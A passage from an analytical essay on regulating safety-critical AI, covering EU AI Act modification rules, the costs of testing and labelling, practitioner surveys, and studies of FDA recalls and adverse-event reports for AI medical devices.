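| The maker retrains the model within limits it described in the first assessment | No, because it planned the change |
| The maker adds blood tests as an input, without having planned to, and accuracy falls below the stated level | Yes |
| The maker starts selling the software for children after an assessment for adults only | Yes, because the intended purpose has changed |
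| The hospital buys new scanners and accuracy falls | Probably not, because the software is the same |

In the last case, only the environment has changed. The provider still has to detect the fall in performance through its monitoring, then correct, withdraw or disable the software if it no longer meets the requirements. But distribution shift alone does not lead to a new assessment, even though it can weaken the original evidence as much as a new model would.

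The definition also does not specify how large an effect on compliance has to be. Bio-creep could therefore fail to trigger a new assessment if the provider considered each small loss separately.

A hospital can become responsible for the provider's duties if it makes a substantial modification to the software, for instance by retraining it on its own patients' data. The original provider must then supply documents and technical access and explain the system's known limitations and failure modes.

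If a company sells at least one unit of a high-risk system in the EU before the new rules start, it can go on selling the same type without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The European Union presents this exemption as a way to give companies time and certainty, but it also gives them a reason to leave a model unchanged. A company that knows of a fault in an older product may find that repairing it also means paying to meet all the new requirements. Medical-device law still applies to such products, so patients keep some protection.

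Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare wants regulators to be able to authorise future changes to a device in advance. It also suggests a staged route in which well-prepared hospitals use a device under extra controls while the maker gathers evidence for full authorisation. In March, its members agreed to consider how surveillance after sale could become part of predetermined change control plans (*Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission*, 2026). Results from hospitals would then help to show whether a planned update had worked.

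### Whether the texts should set thresholds

Engineers often complain that these texts set goals without specifying how to meet them, or how well. The wording supports this complaint, since a company required to make robustness "appropriate" and safeguards "reasonable and adequate" might still not know how much testing in fog is enough.

A safe threshold depends on the hazard and the setting, as Hawkins's 80 metres shows. If the system takes one second to react and the car brakes at 3 m/s², that distance is enough to stop from about 69 km/h. From 97 km/h the car would need about 147 metres, while the factory vehicle needs only five metres. A law that fixed 80 metres for everyone would be too weak on fast roads and unnecessary in the factory.

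A single numerical limit would not suit every system, but standards can still set numerical limits. Guidance for large aircraft allows roughly one failure in 100,000 flight hours if the effects are major, one in ten million if they are hazardous and one in a billion if they are catastrophic. Such limits can be difficult to prove by testing. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets even the limit for major effects would take 300,000 flight hours without a failure, which helps to explain why aviation standards also regulate how engineers develop a system.

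Thresholds for components are less suitable for legislation, because components with the same score can differ in safety. A car travelling at 58 km/h covers the last 80 metres before a stop sign in about five seconds, which is 50 frames at ten frames a second. A detector that misses 5 percent of frames at random will still detect every sign many times. Another might detect 95 of 100 signs in every frame and never detect the other five, perhaps because they are faded. Both score 95 percent, but a car using the second detector would drive past five of every 100 stop signs.

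The permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles matters more, and Hawkins gives no value for it. Engineers can work out what a camera must do to meet such a limit, but choosing the limit means deciding how much risk other road users should bear. A regulator has a better claim than a manufacturer to make that choice, and could set a limit for each kind of hazard while leaving the technical thresholds to the developers.

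The reply is less convincing as a reason to leave out methods, because independent test data, separate results for each slice and a count of independent encounters instead of frames are useful for stop signs, lung scans and factory vehicles alike. A standard could require all of these, along with a stated confidence level, without setting a required error rate. The EU expected technical standards to supply much of this detail, and their delay is one of the reasons it postponed the Act's requirements. If the standards omit these methods, two assessors in 2028 could disagree about whether the same fog test is sufficient.

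## What the work costs and what it achieves

Whether regulators should require such methods depends partly on what they cost and how much harm they prevent. Researchers have estimated the cost of only some parts of the work, mostly in hospitals, and there is even less evidence on the harm prevented.

### Measured costs

Labelling is the easiest part of the work to price. *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?* timed eight radiologists recording 14 facts from each of 2,923 written scan reports. The whole set took 32.8 hours on average and cost about €1,230, or 40 seconds and 42 cents per report. At that rate, labelling the 108,000 cases in the factory's 36-slice test would take about 1,200 hours and cost about €45,000.

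Language models can make some labelling much cheaper. A hybrid pipeline that included one finished the same reports in 1.8 hours for 40 cents, with 98.5 percent accuracy compared with the radiologists' 95 percent. But other doctors had already interpreted the scans and written the reports. Testing a diagnostic model requires deciding what an image shows, which takes more expertise than copying the answer from a text.

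Comparable figures for collecting data are hard to find, and the cost depends heavily on the site. For example, a team that needs images of thick fog has to pay people to wait until fog forms.

Computing adds to the cost, as the overheads at Anthropic and OpenAI show, and hospitals that run AI on their own machines also have to buy hardware. *Paying for clinical AI* cites a case in which servers cost over $200,000 and staff salaries were above $100,000 a year. At those minimum figures, one employee costs more than the servers after two years.

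Seven Swiss hospitals measured the staff time needed to install and test an algorithm that flags patients who may have caught pneumonia in hospital. According to *Implementation of an adaptable semi-automated nonventilator hospital-acquired pneumonia (nvHAP) surveillance system*, the technical work took an average of 198 hours per hospital, ranging from 55 to 437. Staff then had to review 7 to 19 flagged patients to find one with pneumonia. The algorithm may not use machine learning, but a machine-learning model would need the same data extraction, checking and testing.

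Handling an alarm usually takes minutes. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* cites data on symptom alerts from cancer patients at home. Staff resolved 52 percent of these alerts in under five minutes and another 36 percent in five to ten. If sepsis alerts took five minutes each, the 551 additional alerts a day that Wong and colleagues counted during COVID-19 would have taken staff at the 24 hospitals a total of about 46 hours a day.

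Documentation and delayed releases are the largest gaps. Practitioners complain about both, but usually in interviews and without giving hours or weeks.

Even formal economic studies leave out much of the cost. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) cites a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which 28 percent reported the cost of introducing the system and 57 percent the cost of running it. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reports that few studies of AI eye screening include the cost of algorithm errors or outages. Some published figures are assumptions. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence* uses about $890 per monitored admission, an estimate that came from the developer rather than hospital accounts.

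### What practitioners report

Some of the burden comes from not knowing how much work is enough. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed eight people at companies in fields such as cars and telecommunications, and two academics with industry experience. One had been told to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and did not know what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Five said that the safety standards their companies used gave little help with machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, which appeared after the interviews, now gives developers of road vehicles somewhat more guidance.

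The interviewees also described drawbacks of monitors for the product. A car has little spare computing power, so a monitor may need a device of its own. If the monitor has to confirm each detection, it also rejects some correct ones. Engineers must protect the memory and communications that a safety-rated monitor shares with an unrated model, so that faults in the model don't affect the monitor.

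Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, surveyed 30 software engineers, data scientists and other practitioners. When asked to choose their five main problems with deployed models, 19 chose silent failure, in which a model gives a wrong answer without warning, and 17 chose data unlike the training data. To detect model failures, 19 relied on user feedback and 16 on monitoring tools. User feedback is cheap to collect and may be adequate for a shopping app, but for emergency braking that feedback could be a report that the vehicle nearly hit someone.

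The survey is weak evidence of how common these problems are in safety work. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, LinkedIn, Reddit and mailing lists, and only 33 of the 85 people who agreed to take part finished. Many respondents worked on health and fitness, education or finance apps. The researchers were also seeking support for their own protocol, which adds checks and error codes to a model. One respondent worried about the effort of setting up the protocol for every model.

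Complaints about paperwork are clearest in the car industry. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed 12 people about following ISO/PAS 8800, then asked six others to assess the guidance the two had drawn up. The interviewees averaged 21 years in industry, and two thirds worked in Sweden. Some knew the specification, but their companies mostly had no formal process for following it.

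Several engineers described software teams that write the program first and the safety documents afterwards. One said that colleagues saw the older car-safety standard ISO 26262 as an obstacle because it slowed them down. Another said that nobody can write a new safety case for each of thousands of updates, and that companies claim to comply with ISO 26262 without doing everything it requires. Documents written at the end are particularly wasteful, because they take time but come too late to change the design. If a hazard analysis finds a missing fog requirement before data collection, the team avoids a second round of photography.

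Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld recommend checking compliance throughout development, but they did not measure current delays or test whether their approach would shorten them. Most of their participants had no practical experience with ISO/PAS 8800, and many of the complaints concern ISO 26262.

### Who does the work

The company that builds a product often has to test a component it cannot inspect. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees could not tell whether an error came from classification, planning or execution because the supplier kept the details secret. The supplier protects its intellectual property and avoids the work of explaining its model, but the customer has to run more tests to make up for the missing information. In the survey by Abdelkader and colleagues, 14 of the 30 respondents named poor documentation of a model's training and data as one of their main problems.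 The AI Act requires written agreements with suppliers, which could move some of this work back to them.

After delivery, the operator takes over much of the work. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists and legal experts, mostly in the United States, for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. Nearly all knew that models can get worse over time, but their institutions checked models irregularly, and the researchers found no well-funded maintenance plan even at large university hospitals. One participant recalled a laboratory computer system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

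Owens and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have a reason not to look for harm, since the law does not always hold them liable for harm they did not know about. This is an interpretation, which the interviews did not measure. Their evidence also fits the simpler explanation that hospitals reward staff more for introducing new tools than for maintaining old ones.

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe the Mayo Clinic's growing effort to monitor the 17 radiology algorithms it has developed and put into service since 2019. The clinic's radiology, information-technology and digital-health departments share the work. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* proposes regional networks to help small hospitals that lack such resources.

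Operators also correct a model's everyday mistakes. Wang and Wang reviewed 12 deployments of AI for hospital administration, such as software that drafts notes from conversations with patients. At one American health system, clinicians made 1,804 corrections to the drafts from 200 appointments, or about nine per appointment. The benefit can still outweigh this extra work. Nurses at three Taiwanese hospitals had to check every AI-written handover note, but each month the software saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours and cost about $1,900 to $2,500 to run.

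### The burden on small firms

Much of the work of testing does not depend on how many products a company sells. The factory vehicle's test needs 108,000 cases whether its maker sells 20 vehicles or 2,000. The 1,200 hours of labelling would come to 60 hours per vehicle if it sells 20 and 36 minutes if it sells 2,000. The EU's simplified documentation form will save small firms some writing, but it will not reduce the number of test cases. Shared test data could reduce that number, as long as the cases match each firm's conditions of use and stay out of its training data.

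Start-ups also have little financial reason to do more than regulators demand. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue that investors value a young company mainly for reaching milestones such as FDA clearance, not for showing that patients benefit. A trial delays that milestone and may end with a bad result. The argument is plausible, but they do not report what compliance costs a small firm or how many firms have dropped a product because of that cost.

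### Recalls of medical devices

Medical devices provide the largest public record of outcomes. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined all 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8 percent), half within 1.2 years of authorisation.

Two studies examined whether devices with less clinical evidence were more likely to be recalled. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to an FDA recall database and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance. After adjusting for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period, they found the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high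 for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it (95 percent interval 1.6 to 4.7).

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, returned to the 903 devices and modelled the time until a recall. The last column below gives their estimates for a typical radiology device that combines software and hardware and has no earlier safety reports:

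| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated recall risk within a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2 to 12.7%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6 to 16.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6 to 19.2%) |

In the raw counts, manufacturers recalled devices without a study three times as often as devices with one. In the model's estimates, the risk of recall is only about 1.3 times as high, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Device type probably explains part of the raw difference, since manufacturers recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combine software and hardware but only 2.1 percent of software-only devices. The statistical method is also designed to pull uncertain effects towards zero, because there were few recalls and more than 30 possible explanations.

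Ren and colleagues nevertheless call missing information about clinical studies one of the most significant factors. They estimate that it multiplies the rate of recall by 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes a lower rate as well as a much higher one. They counted an effect as evidence of increased risk if the model gave at least an 80 percent probability that the true ratio was above 1, a much weaker standard than the usual 95 percent interval.

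### Why a recall is an ambiguous measure

A recall happens only when a product has a fault and someone finds it and acts. Suppose two manufacturers each sell ten products with a serious fault. One monitors its products closely and recalls eight, while the other finds and recalls only two. The careful manufacturer would look four times as dangerous if we compared recalls, although its competitor has left eight faulty products in use.

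Recall counts also depend on how companies label repairs. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that manufacturers did not report as recalls, so a company that corrects an error without reporting it appears to have fewer recalls than one that reports the same correction.

The same problem affects their largest result. Public companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls, and their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. But the study cannot distinguish this explanation from two others. Public companies may sell more units of each device, which gives a fault more chances to appear, and they may have larger departments for finding and reporting faults.

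The link with clinical validation could also have other causes. A company that pays for a clinical study may also design its product more carefully, and simple devices may be easier to study and less likely to fail. A comparison of existing products cannot show what would have happened if the same company had tested the same device more thoroughly.

"Clinical validation" is also a poor measure of robustness testing. Windecker and colleagues found that, of the 505 devices with a reported study, 12 had a randomised study, 41 had another study that followed patients forward in time, and 193 relied on past data. The public summaries for the other 259 did not state the study design. A study of old scans from one hospital counts as validation here, although it provides little evidence of how the device performs with a different scanner. The recall studies therefore do not test whether slices, monitors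 or written triggers prevent harm.

Direct evidence about patients is rarer still. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. The true number may be higher, because the researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any that the summaries did not mention.

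A regulator could get better evidence by introducing a testing requirement for some types of device a year before others, then comparing errors and injuries per 1,000 uses. It would have to look equally hard for failures in both groups, or the extra attention could make the tested devices appear worse.

### What adverse-event reports miss

Counts of incident reports do not show which AI medical devices are most dangerous, because the FDA's database does not record how often people use each device. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) collected 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in that database, from a dataset of 823 AI devices. Two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood sugar, accounted for 594 of the reports, but their makers may have been more diligent about reporting.

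None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and about a third gave no date. Two classified the event as a death, but nothing in their text suggested that the device was responsible. An injury report about a heart-scan analysis concerned an analyst's mistake rather than the software.

Better forms would still not reveal a gradual loss of accuracy. Babic and colleagues describe a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80 percent chance of a disease, when only 30 have it. Each prediction leaves a 20 percent chance that the patient is healthy, so no single case proves a malfunction. The error becomes obvious only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the diagnoses. Distribution shift can cause this kind of error, so a low number of reports is not evidence that a model has stayed accurate.

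Monitoring results across many patients can reveal such a decline. Wang and Wang report that the accuracy of diagnosis codes at the health system UW Health fell from 79 to 35 percent after it changed a template in its note-writing software. UW Health detected the fall through monitoring, then redesigned the template and trained its staff. This is a single case, and it concerns records rather than injuries.

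### Whether the burden is proportionate

Critics of heavy requirements argue that delaying a useful system can lead to deaths. Suppose a group of factories has 20 collisions with people a year, and an automatic brake would reduce this to ten. Another three months of testing would reduce it to eight. The factories would have 2.5 more collisions during the delay, then two fewer in each year of use, so the improvement would make up for the delay after 15 months of use. For a vehicle that stays in service for ten years, the delay is clearly worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile if the developers could add the same improvement later through an update, or if the three months went into documents that changed nothing.

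The interviews suggest that some of the work is useless in this way. Engineers who write documents after the product is finished, or claim compliance without doing what the standard requires, spend effort without making anyone safer. Babic and colleagues also consider many of the reports about AI devices of limited value and think the reporting burden on manufacturers may be unnecessary.

Defenders of stricter rules reply that when developers skip this work, nurses answer the false alarms, hospitals look for errors the maker could have found, and patients bear the consequences of the errors nobody finds. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study in which Epic's sepsis model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while generating alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. Owens and colleagues add that the harm from such errors tends to fall on groups that have few people in the training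 data and little influence over what developers test.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for most AI medical devices by a year from the original date of 2 August 2027. The delay gives manufacturers more time to prepare, but during that year patients and hospitals have to rely on the older medical-device law, which lacks some of the Act's requirements for AI.

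The evidence does not show how much testing is proportionate, because neither side has measured both the delay testing causes and the harm it prevents. It does give reason to prefer regularly labelling a sample of cases, which can reveal a decline that incident reports miss, over writing documents that nobody uses to make decisions.

Lee and colleagues suggest a compromise: regulators would grant clearances that expire unless the manufacturer provides confirming data. Patients would get a useful device sooner, and the company could earn money while it collected the evidence. But the first patients would face more uncertainty, and a small firm with too few customers to produce the data might lose its clearance even if its device worked well. Hospitals would then have to replace the device, even though nobody had shown it to be unsafe.
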